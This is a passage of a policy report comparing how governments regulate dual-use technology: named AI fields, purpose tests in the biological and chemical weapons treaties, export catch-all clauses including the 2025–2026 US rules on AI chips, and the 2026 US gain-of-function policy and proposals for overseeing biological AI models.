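The timing drew as much attention as the wording. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business. TikTok depends on personalised recommendations, so the new entry gave Beijing a say in any sale that included that technology. The entries on exam marking and speech scoring also look more like Chinese commercial strengths than technologies other countries might use to build weapons. Any government that can name a field as sensitive can do so to protect an industry, and outsiders cannot tell its reasons from the name alone.

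### The wordings side by side

| Rule | What the wording picks out | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's research areas | Whole methods, such as machine learning or computer vision | No federal grant if a researcher has a listed tie |
| US geospatial entry, 2020 | One method for one application, with four technical features | Export licence for all countries except Canada, until January 2023 |
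| US model-weight entry, 2025 | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Export licence, with exceptions; never enforced |
| UK investment rules | Three applications, whatever the method | The buyer must notify the government and wait |
| China's catalogue | Particular techniques and services, such as speech recognition | Export licence |

A hypothetical start-up that counts cars in supermarket car parks from satellite pictures shows how these wordings differ. It would fall under Canada's heading of computer vision if it were improving the method, and under Britain's definition because it identifies objects. The American entry of 2020 would have covered its software only if the software had all four features, so a program that picked out examples automatically, without the user marking any on a screen, would have fallen outside.

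China's catalogue and Canada's list would both cover a team working on speech transcription. The British definition would cover it only if the team's software also tried to work out who was speaking, because that is a way of identifying people.

The developer of a very large closed chatbot would have needed a licence under the 2025 rule to send its weights to many countries. But in Britain, a buyer might be able to acquire the same company without notifying anyone under the AI heading, if the company had not worked on any of the three named purposes.

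### Whether "AI" is too broad to name

Critics argue that "AI" is too broad a label to be informative. The Centre for Future Generations points out that dual-use frameworks try to identify specific uses of a technology, which is very hard with general-purpose AI because even its developers can't test everything it can do. It adds that the bodies running existing regimes may lack the expertise to spot a general ability that would help with several kinds of weapon. When the Centre wrote this, around mid-2024, none of the main international regimes explicitly named advanced AI as dual-use.

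The objection also weakens the argument about attention. If half the projects at a university use machine learning, knowing that the field is sensitive hardly helps a security officer.

Supporters reply that a designation can be narrower than "AI". Canada divides the field into subfields, Britain restricts it to three purposes, and the American rules used detailed features or a numerical threshold. The bureau said that its 2025 rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone, which was a fair description given the threshold of 10^26. The British consultation shows that officials can find out where a definition is too wide by publishing it and listening to the people it would affect.

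The reply works, but each kind of narrowing brings back a problem that naming fields was meant to solve. A detailed technical description comes late, because it cannot be written until there is a product to describe, and a programmer can avoid it by leaving out a feature. A threshold has to be reviewed regularly. The bureau itself expected developers to keep scaling up training several-fold each year, and if computing tripled annually, a company that uses 10^25 operations now would pass 10^26 in a little over two years. Better methods cause the opposite error, because a smaller model can then do what once took a larger one and stay below the threshold. According to the Centre for Future Generations, it is still an open question whether computing power will remain a good guide to ability.

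A definition limited by application stays useful for longer, since tracking people will be sensitive whatever method does it. Such a definition works well for a company with a product and a business plan, but it helps much less with early research, where the same new training method might end up in a surveillance camera or a tractor. A government that wants to name such research early has little choice but to use broad words. Broad words are acceptable if being named puts little burden on a researcher, such as receiving advice or filling in a short form, or if a second, more exact test decides who faces heavier consequences.

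## The case for catch-all clauses

Supporters of catch-all clauses want rules on dangerous technology to cover new inventions without amendment, as a law against poisoning covers newly discovered poisons. Control lists and named fields describe a thing, such as a molecule, a machine or a kind of software, so an inventor can escape them by making something slightly different. A clause about purpose describes what people intend to do with the thing, so it still applies to new inventions. Under the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nerve agent used in Salisbury was already an illegal weapon on the day of the attack, before it was added to the treaty's schedules.

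### How the treaties define a weapon by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that they cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it. The ban is therefore not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out. For example, a country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. The article does not name any bacteria.

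The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a similar test in more detail. In the OPCW's published text, Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Such a chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The same test applies to precursors, which include any reactant used to produce a toxic chemical, at any stage.

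The treaty permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; for protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; for military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, such as rocket fuel; and for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters at home, but the treaty forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

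The test of types and quantities matters because anyone can claim a good purpose. Officials who cannot observe people's intentions can still measure what a laboratory holds. A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify a few grams of nerve agent, but not two tonnes.

The definition of a chemical weapon applies whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. A chemist who makes a new poison in order to kill people has made a chemical weapon, even if no one else has heard of the poison. The same is true of a poison designed by AI software, once someone makes it for that purpose.

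The definition of a chemical weapons production facility also covers plants that make any unlisted chemical with weapons potential, if the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of it a year. Plants that can make less than a tonne fall outside the definition, though their output may still be a weapon.

The biological treaty is weaker on equipment. It bans only weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" to use biological agents for hostile purposes, but a crop sprayer can spread bacteria without being designed to. Switzerland therefore reserved the right to decide for itself what the wording covered. The United States objected that no country could decide that alone, and that the article covered items whose design showed that they had only a hostile use or were meant to be capable of one. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria.

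### How export catch-alls work

Catch-all clauses in export control cover ordinary equipment as well as chemicals and germs. They usually bind a seller who means no harm and may know little about the buyer's intentions, so they have to specify how much the seller must know.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) sets out a basic catch-all clause. Each participating government undertakes to require an authorisation for an unlisted item once officials have told the exporter that a buyer may intend it for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who learns of such an intention without an official warning must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation.

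The EU's dual-use regulation has a similar structure. Under Article 4, reproduced in Respectus' *EU – Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2024), officials can require an authorisation for any unlisted dual-use item by informing the exporter that it is or may be intended for one of three uses. These are nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities. A member state may also require an authorisation when an exporter has grounds for suspicion.

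Suppose a firm in the EU sells milk pasteurisers, which are on no list, to a buyer abroad. If nothing seems wrong, it can ship them. If the buyer's engineer admits that the machines are for a weapons plant, the firm must tell the authorities and let them decide. If an intelligence service finds out but the firm does not, officials can inform the firm, which then needs an authorisation. In a country with a stricter national rule that covers suspicion, the firm would need one as soon as it had good reason to suspect that the machines were for weapons.

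Article 5 extends this approach to human rights. It covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning products specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The forbidden uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The knowledge standards are the same, except that the exporter's awareness depends on what it finds through due diligence, its own checks on the customer and the sale. Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters*, a law firm's summary, explains that the EU added the clause because surveillance technology was changing quickly.

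In the United States, the rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* forbids anyone to export an item covered by the regulations without a licence if they know that it will be used for chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. American law is stricter than the EU's here because an exporter's knowledge triggers the licence requirement without any decision by an official. No exceptions apply, and officials refuse the licence if the export would make a material contribution to such weapons.

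American law also defines knowledge broadly. The definition, which BIS quoted in a 2004 proposal, includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer this awareness if a person wilfully avoids the facts. BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test, but the older wording remained. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, traces the high-probability standard in the export rules to 1996.

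Other sections of Part 744 restrict exports to particular users. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is intended, even in part, for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. It lists some of the organisations, such as Russia's GRU, and officials review licence applications with a presumption of refusal. The section applies to every item subject to the regulations, including everyday goods.

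### Notices, and help that involves no export

BIS can also inform an exporter that a sale needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in a forbidden use. If an official does this by telephone, BIS must send a signed letter within two working days. According to BIS's overview of Part 744, if the notice arrives while the goods are on their way, the shipment must stop until the exporter has a licence. The exporter cannot treat silence from BIS as permission, because it must act on its own knowledge whether or not an official has contacted it.

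An American engineer could help a foreign weapons programme without exporting anything, so the rules also restrict what "U.S. persons" may do. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone inside the United States. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires them to get a licence for any contract, service or employment that they know "may assist or benefit" chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or certain nuclear, missile and military-intelligence activities. BIS's 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, made clear that this applies even when the items involved fall outside the regulations.

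The rule matters for scientists because advice can count as support. The same section exempts published information and fundamental research from its restrictions on work for foreign chip factories, but not from those on work that supports weapons. The EU's rule on technical assistance is less strict. It covers instruction, training and consulting only if they relate to listed items, unless a member state extends it, and it keeps the EU list's exemptions for basic research and public information.

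| Rule | What triggers the duty | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons treaties | The holder's purpose, judged partly by types and quantities | No one may make or keep the agent |
| Australia Group guidelines | An official notice, or the exporter's awareness | An authorisation after a notice; otherwise a report to the authorities |
| EU Articles 4 and 5 | The same, plus grounds for suspicion where national law adds them | The same, with an authorisation on suspicion where national law requires one |
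| US weapons and military-intelligence rules | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability, or an official notice | An export licence |
| US-person rule | Knowledge that the work may assist a forbidden use, or an official notice | A licence for the work itself |

### The 2025 statement on training AI models

On 13 May 2025, BIS applied its existing catch-alls to AI and announced the end of the Biden administration's controls on AI chips and model weights. BIS declared in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm Miller & Chevalier calls this the "AI Model Catch All Policy".

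The statement describes three activities that may need a licence. The first is exporting chips to a cloud provider, which rents out computing power, knowing that it will use them to train models for companies based in those places. The second is a cloud provider or other firm switching chips it already holds to that use. The third is a U.S. person providing a service that helps with such training. Each activity needs a licence when the person also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

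Suppose an American distributor sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to a Chinese start-up. The start-up trains an image-recognition model on them and supplies it to a military intelligence unit. The catch-all requires a licence for the sale if the distributor knows what the model is for. If the distributor knows only that the start-up is Chinese, the statement is less clear. Its three examples refer to training for companies based in China, but its opening condition refers to weapons or intelligence use.

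The bureau also published guidance on warning signs that same day. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's alert, reports that the guidance recommended extra checks on data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that these documents are not regulations but can still give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement, since a company that has read a warning about a certain kind of customer will find it harder to claim it didn't know. The bureau added that it might put foreign firms that train such models on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, even if they have broken no rule.

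The statement still appears to be in effect. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* (2025), an entry in a tracker of technology rules, listed it as adopted and showed no later event. The bureau has since introduced a much more specific rule on the same problem, and the press release announcing that rule (BIS, 2026) does not mention the statement.

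The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 750 of them would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old rule on model weights. The new limit therefore covers customers with far less computing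 power than they would need to train the largest models quickly.

The rule still depends on what the exporter knows, but the exporter now has to know where the customer's owners are and how much computing they are renting, which is much easier to check than a military purpose. Purpose still matters in only one, harmless case, as the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule formally rescinded the Biden-era controls and removed the entry for model weights.

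### When the purpose is out of sight

Critics object that inspecting a laboratory does not reveal the purpose of its work. Two freezers may hold identical vials of the same bacterium, one for a vaccine and the other for a weapon. Quantity is a useful clue to purpose for industrial poisons, but much less so for germs, because a few vials are enough to grow a large batch. Training an AI model also looks much the same whether the customer is a hospital or an army.

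Supporters reply that officials and sellers can look at the circumstances instead. *Chemical and Biological Weapons End Use Check*, an older checklist for American exporters, includes a check for equipment going to an odd place, such as milk pasteurisers bound for a site far from any dairy. Current guidance from BIS lists more "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a buyer turning down routine installation and training.

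Official notices help most when only an intelligence service knows the purpose of an export. The government can use a notice to tell an exporter that a general clause applies to a specific customer or shipment, without publishing what it knows. This would have been useful to the governments that kept quiet about the Novichoks.

A private notice binds only the firm that receives it, however, so the buyer can try another supplier. Australia Group members normally consult a member that has refused a sale before approving it themselves. This rule does not cover refusals under catch-all clauses, although the group encourages members to share information about them. If one country blocks the sale of an unlisted pump, a firm in another may sell the same pump to the same customer without its government consulting anyone.

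### Sellers who do not know

Another objection is that these clauses apply only to sellers who know something about the intended weapons use. A competent weapons programme buys through front companies with plausible websites, and a seller it deceives breaks no rule. Worse, a seller may prefer not to ask what the goods are for.

The American rules deal fairly well with sellers who would rather not ask what a product is for. Under BIS guidance, a firm can rely on what the customer tells it unless a red flag appears, in which case it must look into it. A firm must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing a product's use. If it cannot explain the red flag, it should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

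A large company's knowledge is harder to establish. In discussing a case against an American manufacturer, Export Law Blog complained that neither the definition of knowledge nor the rule against acting on it settles when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. The bureau's guidance partly answers the second question by warning that officials can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm.

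The November 2026 rule narrows the gap further. An exporter that wants to show it lacks knowledge should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag. A careful exporter can still be deceived, but exporters now have much less to gain from staying ignorant.

### A ban without a schedule of visits

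A purpose clause doesn't specify when or where inspectors should look. The Biological Weapons Convention has a purpose test but no control list or inspectorate, so a member may violate Article I in a closed building for years without anyone checking.

Defenders of catch-all clauses usually propose pairing them with a list, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules, so that a gap in the list weakens monitoring without making any weapon legal. The United States does something similar in its rule on exports for military uses or users. The rule covers only listed items for China and a few other countries, but every item under US export regulations for Russia and Belarus.

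The EU can turn catch-all decisions into a shared list. When a member state requires an authorisation under Article 5, the others have 30 working days to review the information. If all of them agree that the same kind of transaction should need one, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. This gives exporters a definite list to check, but it requires the same unanimity that slowed the chemical schedules and the Wassenaar list. The catch-all clause still applies to unlisted items while governments negotiate.

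### Vague wording

GRIP (2022), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that Article 5 was among the most disputed parts of the EU's reform, although some considered it indispensable. Its wording leaves much to judgement. A firm that sells software for analysing mobile phone data may have to decide whether a foreign police force practises "internal repression", and the regulation does not define "aware". Exporters who cannot tell where the line is may ignore the clause or give up lawful sales. Regulators do not see the false alarms that lead to these lost sales.

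The EU responded with guidance, but it took more than three years. The regulation came into force on 9 September 2021, according to the UK government's *NTE 2021/12* (2021), and the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) were approved only on 15 October 2024. Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* notes that the Council's guidelines contain no exhaustive list of products, so exporters must still gather information on each customer and destination. The Council's guidelines do generally exclude products used for purposes such as billing, marketing or network security, which removes many false alarms.

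The American chip controls show the problems that vague rules can cause. In October 2023 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting computing power to such a company, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese firms rented time on advanced chips in neighbouring countries, apparently lawfully. The bureau now says the rule prohibited this from the start, a claim the article harshly criticises. Either companies had been breaking the law for three years without a clear warning, or a broad phrase failed to cover the most obvious way round the rule.

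An exporter in doubt can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion before shipping. That helps a company with a customer, a product and a contract. A scientist starting an open-ended project has none of these, and may have no forbidden purpose either. Both teams that made bird flu spread between mammals were working for public health, so they would have passed a test of purpose.

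## The case for judging research by its expected outcomes

Both bird flu teams planned to make a dangerous virus spread between mammals, which was clear from their plans. Supporters of outcome-based categories therefore think reviewers should ask what an experiment is likely to produce, regardless of the scientist's motives or the microbe used.

Scientists can usually say what results they expect from their own work. A virologist doesn't know who might misuse her findings in ten years, but she has designed her experiment around a particular result. Judging research by its expected outcomes also avoids flagging harmless work on deadly germs. For example, a laboratory that tests disinfectants on anthrax handles a listed bacterium without making it any more dangerous.

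### From seven experiments to a federal policy

American oversight of this kind began with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the National Academies committee behind it. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them. These were experiments that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The report did not limit these categories to particular microbes.

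In one of the cases behind the report, Australian scientists looking for a way to sterilise mice announced in 2001 that their altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated animals. Reviewers would have approved the project if they had judged it by its purpose. They might also have approved it if they had judged its expected outcomes at the start, because the team had not expected the result.

The government then set up an advisory board on biosecurity, which in 2007 proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern. The definition covered research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment. The standard is what informed people would expect, so scientists are not at fault for results nobody could have foreseen. The word "directly" excludes most basic biology,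 which might help a weapons programme only after many further steps.

The first federal policy to use such a definition came out in March 2012, during the dispute over the bird flu papers, and added a list of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax. A project needed review only if it used one of them and reviewers could reasonably anticipate one of seven effects. The effects largely followed the Fink report, but the drafters replaced weapon-making with making a host population more susceptible and re-creating an extinct agent. In 2014, another policy made universities and other institutions responsible for finding such projects.

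Combining the two tests kept the number of reviews small, but it also brought back the weakness of lists, since the 15 included neither the SARS virus nor the related MERS virus. In October 2014 the government had to separately pause funding for some experiments that might make those viruses or influenza more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with another policy, covering pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

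The 2024 policy merged these strands and widened them. One category combined a much longer list of agents with nine outcomes, and another covered work that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. COGR, an association of American research institutions, expected the policy to substantially increase the number of projects that universities would have to evaluate. According to the National Institutes of Health's *News & Announcements*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

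On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research alters a microbe so that it can do something new, such as infect another species. The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they did not finish until 20 July 2026. In the meantime, NIH worked from the order's list of seven outcomes, which NIH's *Implementation Update* reproduces. In June 2025, NIH announced in another notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), that it was ending or suspending projects.

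| Document | Agents covered | Outcomes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any | Seven | Advice to seek expert review |
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2024 policy | A longer list, plus possible pandemic pathogens | Nine for the list, four for pandemic pathogens | Review by the institution, and by a federal department for pandemic pathogens |
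| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seven | A funding ban, or review by an outside body |

### The two thresholds of the 2026 policy

The new policy returns to the Fink report's idea that any microbe might matter, but it attaches a ban. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The seven outcomes are:

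1. making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resist useful treatments or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing the species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
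7. re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The U.S. government policy defines biological agents very broadly. The definition covers microbes that cause disease in any living thing, and also those that spoil food or damage materials, so bread mould probably qualifies. Which research the policy covers therefore depends mostly on a further condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm product.

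Research that meets this condition falls under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. If it only "could potentially result" in one, it counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after outside review.

Suppose plant scientists are studying a wheat fungus that could ruin a national harvest if it became resistant to fungicides. If they set out to produce a resistant strain, they are seeking the third outcome and cannot receive federal money. If their experiment has another aim but might well produce a resistant strain by chance, it goes to review. If they only photograph spores from infected fields, the work needs no review. Under the 2012 policy, all three projects would have gone ahead without review, because its list of 15 agents included no plant diseases.

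Under the policy, research has the "potential" to cause an outcome only if relevant experts expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which rules out results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that threshold has larger consequences because it separates research that is banned from research that can be funded. Experts might agree that a one-in-a-million chance needs no review and that a 60% chance means a ban, but still disagree about a 15% chance.

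Review also has a narrower aim than before. Researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan, and if an experiment would produce a forbidden outcome, the plan must change the experiment so that the outcome does not occur; better locks and air filters are not enough. A footnote directs reviewers to weigh the value of research that contributes to vaccines and other countermeasures, but does not specify how much benefit would be enough.

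### What researchers, institutions and reviewers must do

The principal investigator, who leads the project, must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing before applying for federal money. If she thinks it may, she and her institution analyse the risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. A fuller assessment follows if the agency is considering funding it.

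The researcher must also keep checking once the work begins. If the project develops the potential for a listed outcome, she should stop and tell the agency. If it may already meet the definition of the banned category, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This rule would have covered the mousepox experiment, which reviewers were unlikely to catch at the proposal stage.

An institution that handles such research needs a review entity of at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest, and a named official who certifies every application for federal funds. It must check approved projects at least once a year. It must also report any flagged research it conducts with non-federal money, so federal officials will learn about some privately funded work that they cannot stop by withholding a grant.

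The funding agencies are to create one independent review body for the whole government, above the institutions. Its members are to come from fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents, or within 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. The agency still decides whether to fund the research. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should help outsiders see what it considers acceptable.

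Agencies must look for cases that researchers failed to identify, and the review body can also randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year, though the policy sets no minimum. A researcher who wrongly answered "no" on one proposal a year for three years would therefore have at most about a 58% chance of having at least one answer audited.

Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. This can happen even to researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, and officials may hold an employer responsible for one person's violation. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain money by deception.

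These penalties give scientists good reason to take the attestation seriously, but they also make "maybe" the safest answer. A wrong "no" can end a career, while an unnecessary "maybe" means some paperwork and a delay for the applicant, and the audits cover only "no" answers. One review body for every federal agency could end up with a long queue of projects that nobody thinks are dangerous.

The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, though it warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility. It acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would need new legislation.

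### How much is in force by December 2026

The deadlines are counted from 20 July 2026. The review body was due by 18 October, and guidance for institutions by 17 November. By 16 January 2027, institutions must set up their review entities and agencies must adapt their procedures. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged under the 2025 order stay paused until both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist.

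Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes on *Immediate*, its page of regulatory news with entries up to 16 November, and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. As of early December, no agency appears to have published that guidance, and there is no sign of an operating review body. The policy has formally replaced its four predecessors, but scientists cannot yet submit a project to the new process.

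The policy is also unclear about which institutions need a review entity. CITI Program, a provider of research training, points out that one part of the policy requires one only where research has the potential for dangerous gain-of-function, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-science funding. A small college with a single federal grant to study butterflies would need a five-person committee only under the second part.

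### Lists for partners, and a gap for computers

The policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, which is accurate for microbes, but it still uses lists for foreign partners. Federal money may not support life-science research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Intelligence, agriculture, health and State Department officials were to draw up the lists by 17 November and must review them at least yearly.

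The policy bars federal funding for research in a country of concern whatever its subject, even a study of butterfly migration whose likely outcomes are harmless. For research in other countries, an official judges whether local oversight meets American standards. The policy also leaves the select agent list and the export control lists in force, so a laboratory that stores Ebola virus must still register even if it plans nothing that would trigger the new rules.

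The outcome test excludes almost all computational research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a listed partner. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an actual agent based on that work. An American team with no listed partner could therefore use federal money to design an alarming agent on a computer without breaching the ban.

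Research done entirely on a computer can still lead to harm, because a scientist can publish a design or have it stolen, and a stranger can then build it in a laboratory that receives no American money. There is a reasonable argument for reviewing only laboratory work, since a design can't infect anyone by itself, many designs would fail if someone built them, and software that predicts how viruses change is also useful for vaccines. But the policy itself lists "information hazards", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread, among the possible consequences of research. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design dangerous agents.

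The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, rather than set a rule. This is effectively a watch list with one entry. The policy gives the group no task except monitoring, though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as a new oversight body. The policy does not say when the group will first meet, who belongs to it or what its findings should lead to.

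### Pandemic preparedness

The sharpest criticism of the ban is that it will stop work people need during outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that shutting down such broad categories of research will impede the response to infectious disease. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather pay for safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. In August, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics.

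In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research. He argues that the two authors confuse gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind. He strongly supports research on natural viruses, including deadly ones, because they already threaten people, but he objects to making more dangerous ones. He asks critics for one example of dangerous gain-of-function work that helped to produce a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine.

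The U.S. government makes a similar case on its summary page, presenting the policy as a single clear standard in place of several complex and subjective ones. It says it does not intend to impede basic research or prohibit essential medical products. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

Much of this dispute is about which research counts as dangerous. Scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test vaccines, which changes the species the virus infects, the fifth outcome on the policy's list. If the adapted virus poses little threat to people, Wain-Hobson can call the work ordinary gain-of-function research, and the policy should allow it. If a cautious university official sees a listed outcome and possible societal consequences, the same work could wait months for review or never start. Critics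 and supporters could agree that vaccine tests should continue but disagree about whether this policy protects those tests.

*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy's vague language could complicate matters. Government auditors had already found in 2023 that officials needed a clearer standard for "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 policy.

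The guidance still to come could settle many of these cases with worked examples. Rules for companies that make DNA to order have had the same problem. From October 2026, companies were to check what a sequence does, rather than whether it resembles a listed one. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

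### Capabilities of concern in biological AI

Some biologists want oversight to cover more computational work. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research of concern should reflect the risks of AI, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Two other proposals give some idea of what an outcome test for AI might involve.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Jaspreet Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues draw on biologists' experience with dangerous experiments to ask which abilities of an AI model could lead to the same results. They would give priority to abilities that could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, such as making it much easier to re-create a dangerous extinct virus or to produce a new pathogen that could spread widely among people, animals or crops. Developers would test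 for these abilities before releasing a model so that they could add safeguards first.

A threshold on training computation would sort models differently than a review of their expected outcomes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations. That rule could have covered a large model that predicts crop yields from plant genes and missed a small one that was very good at improving viruses.

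The approach also changes the timing of review. A virologist can say before she starts what her experiment is meant to produce, but a developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it. The developer can predict some abilities from the training data and the project's purpose, and a funder could ask about those. Finding the rest requires testing the finished model, and by then copies may be on many computers.

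The most convincing test of whether a model can design a dangerous virus would be to build one of its designs, which is what reviewers want to prevent. Evaluators therefore have to use harmless stand-ins or the judgement of specialists, and a model may do better or worse on a stand-in than on the real task. They also have to decide what counts as a meaningful contribution. A model that repeats what any virology textbook explains adds little risk, even if its answers sound alarming.

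### Sorting the training data into tiers

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the 2026 paper that called for a neutral arbiter, applies the test earlier, to training data. Its premise is that a biological model's abilities depend heavily on the data used to train it. The paper proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, similar in name to laboratory biosafety levels. They rank types of pathogen data by how much each would be expected to contribute to a model's dangerous abilities if used in training. Higher levels have stricter technical restrictions.

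A health agency might hold two sets of files on the same virus. One contains genetic sequences from patient samples, and the other records laboratory measurements of which changes made the virus spread better. Both would fall under the same rules on a list of pathogens. A tiered scheme could leave the sequences fairly open and keep the measurements on a secure system, where approved researchers could use them without taking a copy away.

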